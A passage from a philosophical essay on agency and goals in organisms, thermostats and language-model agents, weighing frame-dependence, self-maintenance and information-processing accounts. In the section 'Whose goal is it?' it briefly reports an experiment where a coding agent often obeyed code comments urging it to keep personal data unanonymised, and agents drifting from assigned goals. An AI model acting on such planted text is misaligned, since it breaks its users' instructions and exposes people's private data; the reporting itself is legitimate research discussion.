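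They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, even on a 15-by-15 grid. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from the model's imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

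Some of that agreement may be luck. In a grid with few walls, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. Among the grids that produced any errors, agreement was 88% in those with the fewest walls and 37% in the densest mazes, as we would expect if luck played a part.

Finding the goal's position in a model is also weaker evidence than finding a goal. The position was in the text the model had just read, and a model that was avoiding the square would need to record it too. The evidence would be stronger if changing the recorded position made the model head for the new one. In preliminary attempts, Arghal and colleagues changed the model's choices only when they altered its activity at every layer at once, and only at particular points in the text. They leave open whether the information their probes read guides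 the model's moves. Other probes predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy once it had finished reasoning, but their accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences.

### Whose goal is it?

A software agent consists of a trained model, a prompt, and a program that supplies memory and tools. The text it produces usually portrays a character, such as a helpful assistant. Researchers disagree about which of these has the goal.

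*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes a language model agent as typically constituted by a prompt that states its identity and objectives. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly locates an agent's working identity in whatever text the model is processing at the time. The portfolio experiment gives this view some support, because GPT-5.1 started pursuing the opposite goal as soon as the researchers rewrote its instructions. But a prompt can't pursue a goal by itself. The model pursues the goal stated in the prompt because training has made it inclined to do so.

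Differences between models show that training contributes more than this general inclination. In the coding experiment, Saebo and colleagues told agents to anonymise personal data, but comments in the code argued that the full data would be more useful. Grok Code Fast 1 often gave in to the comments, while GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. The prompt, tools and tasks were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

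Another view attributes the goal to a character the model plays. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Shanahan and colleagues that a language model in conversation is role-playing an agent specified by the prompt, and that much of its apparent goal-directedness comes from the role. A model's character can change while its weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, playing an engineer, said that it was both an engineer and a language model. After researchers altered its internal activity to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. This is evidence that the model's description of itself changed, but it doesn't show whether the model's goals changed too.

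A coding agent that plays a diligent engineer really does change the code, whereas an actor who plays a poisoner doesn't poison anyone, because the actor's own goals prevent it. If a goal is a state that a system tends to bring about, then the engineer's goal is also a goal of the system that plays the engineer. Distinguishing the character's goals from the system's still matters for prediction, because a goal that belongs to a character should disappear when the character changes. The coding experiment can't show whether a goal belongs to the character or the system, since training also shapes the assistant character that these models normally play. Giving one model the same task with several characters, and checking which goals persist, would be more informative.

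The remaining candidate for the agent is the whole system of language model, stored files and surrounding program. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents whose beliefs, desires and plans are kept in files written in ordinary language. The program passes these files to the model, which does most of the thinking and which the paper compares to the cerebral cortex. A desire stored this way can outlast any one conversation. The takeover experiment also fits this view. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to its goal when it started afresh but drifted when it inherited GPT-4o mini's record. Its weights and assigned goal were the same in both cases, so the record made the difference.

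Some philosophers would deny that even the assembly of prompt, model and record has goals of its own, because it lacks the autonomy of a living thing. If we set that objection aside, the assembly is the best candidate for explaining what a software agent does, since changing any of the three parts can change what the agent pursues. It is less useful for predicting what happens when someone replaces a part. If a company installs a new model but keeps the old instructions and files, the agent may still state the same goal but give it up more easily under pressure.

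## Whether agency lies in the system or in the description

Whether a thermostat passes a test for agency depends partly on whether we count its designer as part of the system and on which variables we include in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these.

1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does in pursuit of them.
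2. Nobody can judge whether a system meets any of these conditions without a prior commitment, for example about where its boundary lies.
3. The choice of commitment is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, whether a system is an agent is relative to a set of such commitments, which they call a reference frame.

### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Similarly, we can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and its best policy can differ between the two. But choosing a boundary is just choosing which system to ask about. A person and a stick together weigh more than the person alone, but this doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate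 a reply of this kind and say their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

The next condition is being the source of one's actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. The energy in a bird's wings came from its food, though, so someone has to decide how far back to trace the energy. Abel and colleagues rely mainly on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables can determine whether a causal model contains an agent. However, a model that leaves something out may be wrong. If a model without the wrecking ball implies that the wall fell by itself, we can refute it by keeping the ball still. To show that the source of an action depends on the frame, we would need two models that include everything relevant and still differ on the source.

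Goals look more like part of the description, because they are so easy to invent. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which might have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock that might have the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Abel and colleagues also note that without intervention, behaviour does not determine a system's reward, so an observer who only watches needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to dismiss these examples. Interventions do rule out both. If someone adjusts the heater so that the same signal produces 25 degrees, the broken thermostat will keep sending that signal. The rock will do nothing different if observers start to doubt that it is a rock, or if they leave.

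A policy that always gives the same action for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, since different inputs produce different actions, but not if only a change in the policy counts. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. So "adaptive" is incomplete until we say what the system adapts to. "Soluble" is incomplete in the same way, since salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, though what it does in each liquid doesn't depend on us.

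So the argument depends heavily on the premise that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is its least supported premise. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and that choice wouldn't be arbitrary. In discussing the source of action and adaptivity, they also claim only that plausible frames can give different results for some systems, or many. Plausible frames might differ on thermostats, for example, but all classify an adult human as an agent and a lump of granite as a non-agent.

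### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behaviour nor internal states provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. The behavioural measure they mainly criticise is maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than guessing does.

In one example, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so a mouse searching hard scores zero, just like one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but we could test for that interest by putting cheese in the grid and watching what the mouse does. The example shows that a score from one environment can miss a goal, but it doesn't show that there is no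 goal to find.

They also point out that goals can always be divided more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and it may want to eat now or later. A tennis player may want just to win or to win by a wide margin. As with the cat at the mousehole, experiments can rule out some of these goals but not all. Still, we can be unsure which goal the mouse has without doubting that it has one, because on every one of these hypotheses it should find a way round a new obstacle between it and the cheese.

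Measurement gets harder with two mice, because each one's best move depends on what the other will do. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit on measurement, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to measure. A chess position can have a best move even if nobody can calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

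To test whether goals can be found inside a system, researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that a goal has no internal signature because so many different sets of weights can achieve it.

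The experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The networks sorted points and didn't act on anything, so their "goals" were only the tasks they had been trained on. We could presumably tell many of them apart by giving them points from both tasks. We can also look inside a system by studying its activity instead of its weights. Arghal and colleagues could roughly locate the goal square from a language model's activity, though they couldn't show that this information guided the model's moves.

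Rajcic and Søgaard's other point about internal states is harder to answer. A mouse may be searching for cheese but register only that it wants something yellow. Its goal then depends partly on which yellow things are around, so someone could discover it by examining the mouse and its surroundings, but not by examining the mouse alone.

They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. But fit is partly a fact about the system, because if the same model predicts one mouse well and another badly, the mice must differ.

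### Relative facts are still facts

Kagan and colleagues object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of the observer's perspective, and therefore not an objective feature of a system. This doesn't follow, because a property can be relative to a frame of reference and still be objective, as velocity is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and if she thought she was sitting still, she would be wrong in both frames.

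*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar view of agency. Its formal measures depend on several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. The paper denies that this makes the results "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices specify what is being described. It compares systems only under matching choices, just as we compare the speeds of two cars by measuring both relative to the road.

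The analogy with velocity is incomplete because physicists have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency, and they leave the exact definition of a frame to later work. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell whether two people who disagree about a thermostat are describing the same facts in different frames or whether one of them is wrong.

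Kagan and colleagues try to avoid frames altogether by sorting systems according to how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of what the system has done. Only Class III systems can be agents, although not all of them are.

This classification also depends on how we describe a system. Kagan and colleagues place "classic on/off thermostats" in Class I, but they list "Bang Bang thermostats", which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. A thermostat with a gap between its two switching temperatures does have a kind of memory. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on the description. In their formula for a Class III system, a fixed second rule changes the first. We could therefore describe the same system as following one fixed rule with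 a larger memory, which would put it in Class II. This closely resembles Abel and colleagues' point about adaptivity.

### Patterns that are there to be missed

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a way to treat things that depend on a description as real. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, and in a ring it lies in empty space, but it helps us predict when a lorry will tip over. He contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but it is hard to imagine a scientific use for it.

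The website Geometry Matters explains that, under Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every bit, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. It illustrates this with six 65-kilobyte images that contain increasing amounts of noise. Compression reduces them to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. The first image is almost all pattern, and the last has none that the compression can use. An image can therefore contain more or less pattern, and the amount doesn't depend on whether a viewer notices it.

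A pattern can be real in this sense without being an agent. A year of readings from a thermostat would compress very well, but "on at 19 degrees, off at 21" would compress them about as well as "keep the room near 20". The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett had another criterion besides economy, called projectability, which is roughly whether a pattern continues to hold in new cases. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, the switching rule still predicts what the thermostat will do, but the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees does not. For Adams and Dickinson's rats, the goal was the better predictor. They pressed a lever less after illness had put them off the food it used to deliver, which "it presses because it wants that food" predicts and "it presses when it sees the lever" does not. Although we chose these descriptions, we did not determine which of them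 would keep predicting correctly.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, hold that a goal exists whenever treating a system as having one helps us control it as well as predict it. They call the detection of agency "observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical". It can be both because an observer without the right tools may fail to detect an agent, while experiments still determine which tools work. One sign that we have found a good level of description is that a little effort produces a large result. For example, turning up a thermostat to warm a house is much easier than working out when to switch the heater on and off all day.

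Efficient control can't be sufficient for having a goal, since one push can topple a thousand dominoes. Levin and Resnik also require at least persistence and plasticity, which would exclude the dominoes because a falling row stops if we remove a few pieces. They count a thermostat as an agent on this basis, but not granite. A harder problem is that the best description depends on what someone wants to do. An electrician repairing the thermostat needs its wiring diagram, but the householder needs only the dial. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, likewise find that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and suggest new hypotheses, but risk leaving things out. A description's usefulness can therefore justify choosing it for a particular purpose, but doesn't show that it is best for every purpose.

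### Relative, vague or a matter of degree

It can be hard to tell whether a system is an agent even if agency doesn't depend on the observer, though people often treat hard cases as evidence that it does. Day and night illustrate the difference between relativity, vagueness and degree. It can be day in London while it is night in Sydney, so whether it is day is relative to a place. "Day" is also vague, so at dusk there may be no definite answer to whether it is still day, even if we specify that we mean in London. Brightness is a matter of degree, and a light meter can measure it precisely.

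The thermostat raises all three issues.

| Issue | Question about the thermostat | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a frame | Does its designer count as part of the system? | Saying which system we mean |
| Vagueness | How many kinds of change must it adapt to before it is an agent? | Choosing a cut-off, if we need one |
| Degree | How many kinds of change does it adapt to? | Testing it |

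Whether agency is relative to a frame is a separate question from whether it comes in degrees. We could agree on a frame and still have borderline cases, or measure adaptation exactly and still disagree about how much of it agency requires. Abel and colleagues give four conditions that treat agency as all or nothing, though they allow that someone could develop a version with degrees. Either version could be relative to a frame.

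A property that comes in degrees can also be entirely absent. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne illustrate this in *Biological agency* (2025) with the wingless dinosaurs from which birds evolved. It doesn't help to say that these dinosaurs could fly, only less well than birds. Similarly, they argue that the gradual evolution of human agency is no reason to attribute a little of it to bacteria.

### Is agency an empirical property at all?

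DiFrisco and Gawne take a more radical position than frame-dependence. They accept that agency is a useful concept for humans, and possibly for other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates, but they deny that it is an empirically meaningful property of organisms in general. They argue against biologists who hold that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

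DiFrisco and Gawne argue that a goal explains nothing unless we can detect it by something other than the outcome. Animals tend to die whatever path their lives take, and most living things tend to stay near the ground, but nobody thinks these are their goals. If a stem cell dies instead of developing into a specialised cell, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether dying was its goal. They think natural selection provides the only independent basis for identifying goals in simple organisms, where being goal-directed just means being adapted.

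They also question the idea that the whole organism controls its parts. To test a cause, experimenters change it and see what happens, but nobody can change a whole cell without changing some part of it. Biologists already know which molecules detect the sugars and turn on the relevant genes when *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose. We may say that the bacterium "chooses" to switch, but some purely chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns, and this description gives us no way to exclude them.

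The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that treating agency as a rival to mechanisms is a category error, because agency is something for mechanisms to explain. Photosynthesis is real even though it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. Natural selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn or when a fox will give up. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how animals combine hunger, danger and experience in such decisions, and could look for what these decisions have in common with those of simpler organisms.

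Ball is right that something can have a mechanism and still be real, but another of his examples illustrates the sceptics' worry. He describes a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing a bacterium much as a fox pursues a hare, but phages can't propel themselves and mostly drift into bacteria. The comparison with photosynthesis also doesn't show that agency is a single phenomenon throughout life. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific concept of agency must have a place among causes and be indispensable to some explanation. Ball makes a good case that agency meets the first requirement, but DiFrisco and Gawne mainly question whether it meets the second.

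Devaluation tests count against part of the sceptics' case, the claim that attributing goals is arbitrary when a system can't report its mental states. Rats can't report theirs, but the tests can distinguish a rat that presses a lever for a particular food from one that presses out of habit. Both rats looked the same before the test, so the goal isn't just another name for the outcome. DiFrisco and Gawne could reasonably reply that rats also have complex nervous systems, but they would be conceding that goals can be tested without self-reports.

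Evidence against the sceptics' claim about simpler organisms would have to come from a similar test. Suppose an attractive chemical began to harm a bacterium in a way its ancestors had never encountered. If that same cell stopped swimming towards the chemical but still approached others, neither general damage nor selection over generations could explain the change. The sceptics could still say that the cell had an evolved mechanism for learning, and they would probably be right. To show that the concept of agency adds something, researchers would need to use it to make successful predictions across organisms with very different mechanisms. For example, an organism's success in adapting to one set of unfamiliar changes might predict its success with another set better than knowledge of its mechanisms does. Levin and Resnik believe that experiments on cells and tissues are already producing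 discoveries of this general kind. If performance on different tests were unrelated, the sceptics would have good reason to say that "agency" is one name for many separate mechanisms.

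## Self-maintenance and internal organisation as conditions

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because a householder set the dial to 20. If the room stays cold, the householder shivers but the thermostat is unharmed. A bacterium, however, dies if it fails to find food. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference determines whether a system is an agent. In their view, goal-directed behaviour makes a system an agent only if the goal is the system's own, which depends on the system's internal organisation.

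### Three conditions

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the usual starting point. It derives three conditions for minimal agency from the idea that an agent does something by itself according to a goal or norm.

- *Individuality*: the system's own activity separates it from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system, and not its surroundings, is the active source of the interaction between them.
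- *Normativity*: the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

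Only the bacterium meets all three conditions. The kitten benefits from the warmth, but its mother provides it. The tremor comes from the person's own muscles but serves none of her goals.

A system needs more than a clear outline to be an individual. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a workplace only because someone uses them together. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. If such networks exist, some boundaries are not just an observer's arbitrary choice.

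Asymmetry is harder to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird gets much of its energy from the wind. Another is that changes in the agent reliably come before changes in its surroundings. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are in nearly the same physical situation almost all the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings:

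dS/dt = F_Q(S, E), dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), Δp = H_T(S).

Here S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other under a set of conditions, Q. In the third, the system changes p, which is part of Q, during some period T. The diver changes p when she pushes off from the edge, and gravity then makes her fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as one more variable, so this part of the definition still depends on how the modeller describes the system.

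Barandiaran and colleagues don't classify the thermostat, but we can apply their conditions to it. It arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because it changes how the room gains heat when it switches the heater on. It fails the individuality condition, because its parts don't keep one another going. It also fails the normativity condition, because the householder sets the standard of 20 degrees. They do say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a good model of an agent.

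### How self-maintenance is supposed to ground goals

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, norms come from the possibility of failure. A cell can fail to repair its membrane, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A cell continues to exist only under certain conditions, so those conditions are good for it whether or not anyone judges them to be.

A candle flame also helps to keep itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. To separate cells from flames, *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) distinguishes processes from constraints. A constraint affects a process but stays the same, in the relevant respects, during that process. *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025) gives the example of an enzyme, which speeds up a chemical reaction and comes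 out unaltered. Blood vessels are also constraints, because they direct the flow of blood and hardly change in the time blood takes to go round the body.

Over longer periods, constraints wear out and need replacing. A set of constraints has *closure* if each member depends on at least one other for its replacement or repair, and at least one other depends on it in the same way, as in a cell.

1. Enzymes speed up the reactions that supply energy and building materials.
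2. The enzymes break down, and ribosomes build new ones by following instructions in messenger RNA.
3. The ribosomes break down too, and the cell needs enzymes to make new ones.
4. The membrane holds the enzymes and ribosomes together, and enzymes make the molecules that renew the membrane.

A thermostat's metal strip is also a constraint, because it directs a current that leaves it unchanged. But if the strip corrodes, no other part of the thermostat replaces it. Similarly, a candle's wick guides the wax to the flame, but the flame burns the wick and never rebuilds it.

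Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that closure gives purposes a natural basis. A cell and its parts maintain each other, so what a part does helps to explain why it still exists. The organisation thus determines itself, which they think could also help to explain norms and biological functions.

The argument shows what a cell needs to continue, but it less clearly shows that continuing is the cell's goal. A sceptic can accept that a cell without food will die and still ask why this counts as failure. Defenders can reply that the cell's parts are there because of what they contribute to the whole, which isn't true of the parts of a rock that happens to last. This is a real difference, but calling it a norm is a further step. Closure also supports only goals that help the system survive, and animals pursue many that don't.

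### Eight criteria for acting as a whole

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask whether an organism is itself the cause of its actions. They consider three reasons to doubt it. The environment might determine everything the organism does, some part of the organism might cause all of its actions, or all the causation might happen at the level of particles. They propose eight criteria that would answer these doubts if a system met them.

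| Criterion | What it means | Doubt it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | The environment determines everything |
| Persistence | The system lasts through its own continual activity | One part does all the work |
| Endogenous activity | The system starts activity itself and does not only react | The environment determines everything |
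| Holistic integration | Its parts constantly affect one another | One part does all the work |
| Low-level indeterminacy | The physical details do not fix what happens next | Particles do all the work |
| Multiple realisability | Different physical details can have the same effect | Particles do all the work |
| Historicity | Evolution or learning has given its internal signals a meaning | Particles do all the work |
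| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes are good or bad for the whole system | One part does all the work |

Bacteria illustrate holistic integration. Textbooks describe a chain of reactions from a bacterium's food receptors to its flagellum, but the cell's metabolic state changes how that chain operates. An experimenter who holds the metabolic state constant will see a simple chain partly because of that choice. Neurons illustrate multiple realisability. Many neurons fire when they receive enough signals within a short time. Such a neuron would still fire if the timing of the signals changed slightly, so the cause of its firing is the overall pattern of signals rather than the exact timing of each one.

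This argument about patterns is persuasive, but it doesn't need low-level indeterminacy. Even if physics were deterministic, small changes in timing would not change whether the neuron fired. Quantum randomness also affects thermostats and rocks, so it doesn't help distinguish agents from them. If physicists discovered that the randomness was only apparent, we would have little reason to conclude that bacteria don't act.

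Potter and Mitchell treat all eight criteria as matters of degree and expect systems to differ in which ones they meet well. A thermostat would do reasonably well on multiple realisability, since countless arrangements of molecules in its strip close the same circuit. It would do badly on persistence and normativity, because it does nothing to maintain itself and a cold room does it no harm.

### Adding anticipation

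*A Matter of Time* builds on closure but denies that closure is enough for agency. It separates four conditions that other accounts often treat as one.

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the constraints it depends on.
- *Goal-directedness*: its activity favours states in which it can survive.
- *Agency*: it adjusts its interactions with the environment in anticipation, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself.
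- *Open-endedness*: it can change what it is able to sense, do or treat as relevant.

Time matters because the parts of a cell act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. A cell must make new enzymes while the old ones still work, so what it does now affects whether it will have what it needs later. A thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent because its designers chose what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success. Some artificial chemical compartments grow and reproduce, but they don't qualify either unless something inside them steers their activity towards conditions they will need in future.

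The paper also proposes measurements, partly to answer the charge that "agency" is an empty label. One is a *semantic closure index*, based on the parts that turn signals into responses:

SCI = (total weight of the working parts that the system makes or maintains itself) / (total weight of all such parts).

Each part's weight reflects how much the system's survival depends on it. If a system has four equally important parts of this kind, all working, and maintains three of them itself, it scores 0.75. A thermostat scores zero because a factory made its sensor and switch.

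Another measure tests for anticipation in two steps. Researchers first check whether knowing a system's internal state improves their predictions of its future survival. They then disrupt that state and check whether the system becomes worse at acting to stay alive than a system with the same amount of general damage. The second step matters because an internal state might accompany successful behaviour without guiding it. *A Matter of Time* describes this programme as preliminary, but says what would count against a claim of agency, such as a finding that disrupting the supposed anticipatory state made no specific difference.

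### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues also look inside the system, but they examine how it processes information rather than how it maintains itself. Their three classes have the following equations, where I is the input, R is the response and ε is random noise.

- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The system only scales its input. The scaling factor α may change over time, but not because of the input.
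- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). A fixed rule, T, transforms the input, and may use a memory of earlier inputs.
- Class III: R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t). The rule T itself changes after each response, in a way that G specifies.

They simulated one device for each class. The first was a "thermostatic switch". The second was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third was a memristor with extra circuitry that slowly adjusts how strongly it responds, based on averages of its past activity.

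Kagan and colleagues looked for memory by feeding each device a regular wave and plotting output against input. If the same input produces different outputs depending on what came before, the plot forms a loop. They looked for adaptation by fitting straight lines to successive four-second stretches of data, to see whether the strength of the response changed, and by measuring the delay between a change in the input and the matching change in the output.

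| Test | Thermostatic switch | Ideal memristor | Adaptive memristor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output against input | Two fixed responses, no loop | A loop that repeats | A loop that gradually shifts |
| Strength of response | Constant | Settles to a constant | Rises as the input speeds up |
| Delay | None | Small and constant | Grows over time |

In the test of response strength, Kagan and colleagues used an input that sped up from one cycle every ten seconds to ten cycles a second, so any device that responds differently to fast and slow signals could seem to adapt. A simple low-pass filter, which they put in Class II, lets slow signals through more strongly than fast ones, so its measured response would fall during the test even though its rule never changed. The other tests avoid this problem because they repeat the same wave, but a component that was wearing out could still drift. A better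 test would give two copies of a device different histories and then compare their responses to the same input.

The simulated thermostat is also odd, because a timer flips its switch at regular intervals whatever the input. A real thermostat switches in response to the temperature, and it discards information, since "on" could mean that the room is at 12 degrees or at 17. This fits the definition of Class II, which explicitly allows a fixed rule to apply a threshold, so listing on/off thermostats under Class I as well seems to be a mistake.

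### Must an agent change its own rules?

Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents. Their Class III includes recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier activity back into later processing. But after training, such a network's weights usually stay fixed and only its internal state changes. Kagan and colleagues put the ideal memristor in Class II for this reason, so a trained recurrent network with fixed weights should be in Class II too.

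Such a network could still act skilfully. Suppose engineers train one to steer a robot mouse over many kinds of icy floor. On a new floor, the network might detect from the first few slips which way the ice carries the mouse, and then change the mouse's direction, while its weights stay fixed. It would pass the test of counterfactual adaptation, but Kagan and colleagues would have to deny that it could be an agent. They could reply that the network's internal state is part of its rule, which would put the network in Class III. But the ideal memristor would then belong there too, and nothing would separate the two classes.

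Being in Class III isn't enough for agency either, as Kagan and colleagues accept. The adaptive memristor shows why. One of its adjustments follows the equation

db/dt = γ(η* − η̄),

where b is an amount the circuit adds to its input, η̄ is the recent average of its internal state, and η* is a target value that the designers chose. When the average is below the target, b rises. This is the same kind of feedback as in a thermostat, except that the circuit regulates itself instead of a room. It pursues nothing beyond that target. Kagan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that adaptivity could count as "a minimal expression of agency", which is hard to reconcile with calling it necessary but not sufficient.

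### Why language models are said to fall short

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They grant that a model would count as an agent on the view that having a mind consists in drawing suitable inferences from representations of the world. But they think this view is too generous, because an action is more than an output.

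They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself, and running it doesn't change its weights. It is also unclear whether the system is the model, the text it processes or the hardware, which would run any other program just as well. The model fails the normativity condition because its developers choose the function that training optimises, and the model doesn't risk breaking down if it performs badly. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because a prompt starts it and it stops when its output is complete.

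Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge what language models can do. They call a model's output "purpose-structured", because people with purposes wrote the text the model learned from, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some agency by leaving himself notes. Engineers similarly give models stored files, plans and tools.

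These additions weaken the argument about asymmetry, because a software agent can continue for many steps after a single request. They also weaken one piece of evidence about normativity, that models never notice their mistakes unprompted, because a coding agent can discover without help that its repair has not worked. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that this is still a failure only by the user's standards. That reply doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, so better performance alone could not answer it.

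### Does an agent have to be alive?

The main objection to this approach is that it makes being alive a condition of agency by definition. The objection applies most clearly to *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024), which defines agency as an organism's autonomous activity in maintaining its life functions and operating within its environment. Its examples include metabolism, a heartbeat and the growth of a plant. The paper also claims that there is no life without agency, which follows almost immediately from the definition. The same definition excludes robots, however they behave.

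Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer, because their definition doesn't require metabolism, their main example. They hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Patterns of brain activity or habits could also form a self-sustaining network. A habit of daily running, for example, lasts only if the person keeps running, and it may support other habits, such as going to bed early. *A Matter of Time* likewise allows that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints and met the other conditions. Mossio and Bich think such closure is highly unlikely outside biology, but this is a prediction and not part of the definition.

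So artefacts could own goals in principle, but it's less clear what would make a goal their own. A system can own a goal that something else gave it. Natural selection gave bacteria their tendency to seek food, and people get many of their goals from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a social norm can come from outside, provided that the individual adopts it and success or failure has some effect on the individual. Suppose a software agent had to earn the money for its own computing time, repaired its own files, and shut down for good if it ran out of money. Its designers would have given it the goal of earning money, but its existence would depend on achieving that goal. It would still rely on chips that others made, but animals also rely on things they don't make, such as oxygen. The agent would come much closer to meeting the three conditions than an ordinary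 chatbot, even if both wrote exactly the same replies.

A further difficulty is that agents sometimes act against their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, which is clearly an action. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that she is preserving a different self, made up of her habits, interests and commitments. But if acting on any commitment counts as preserving the self that has it, almost any goal counts as self-maintenance, and the condition excludes very little.

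Self-maintenance seems more relevant to whether anything is at stake for a system than to whether the system can act. The experiments showing that rats press a lever for a particular food required the rats to be alive only so that they could take part. If a robot changed its behaviour as the rats did when its actions had different effects or its outcomes lost their value, it would be odd to say that only the rats were acting. We could say that the robot acts for goals that matter only to someone else.

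## Cells, organisms and colonies: which level is the agent

A honeybee colony consists of bees, whose organs consist of cells. When the colony stores honey for the winter, the goal could belong to the colony, the bees or both. One way to decide is to look for the level at which something keeps itself alive, an idea Bourrat and Barron turn into a test. Michael Levin instead thinks that agents exist at many levels at once, with goals of different sizes.

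### Moving a part to see whether it survives

In the relocation test, a thought experiment, we move an entity to another place in the environment where such things normally live. If it can sustain itself and reproduce there for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. If it can survive only in one particular position, it is part of a larger machine, and any goal probably belongs to the machine.

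The entities Bourrat and Barron consider include the retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that can insert copies of itself elsewhere in the genome.

| Entity | New place | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gene | Elsewhere in the nucleus | The cell generally can't copy it, because it lacks a site where copying starts | No |
| Human chromosome | Elsewhere in the nucleus | It has such sites, so the cell can copy it | Only within the nucleus |
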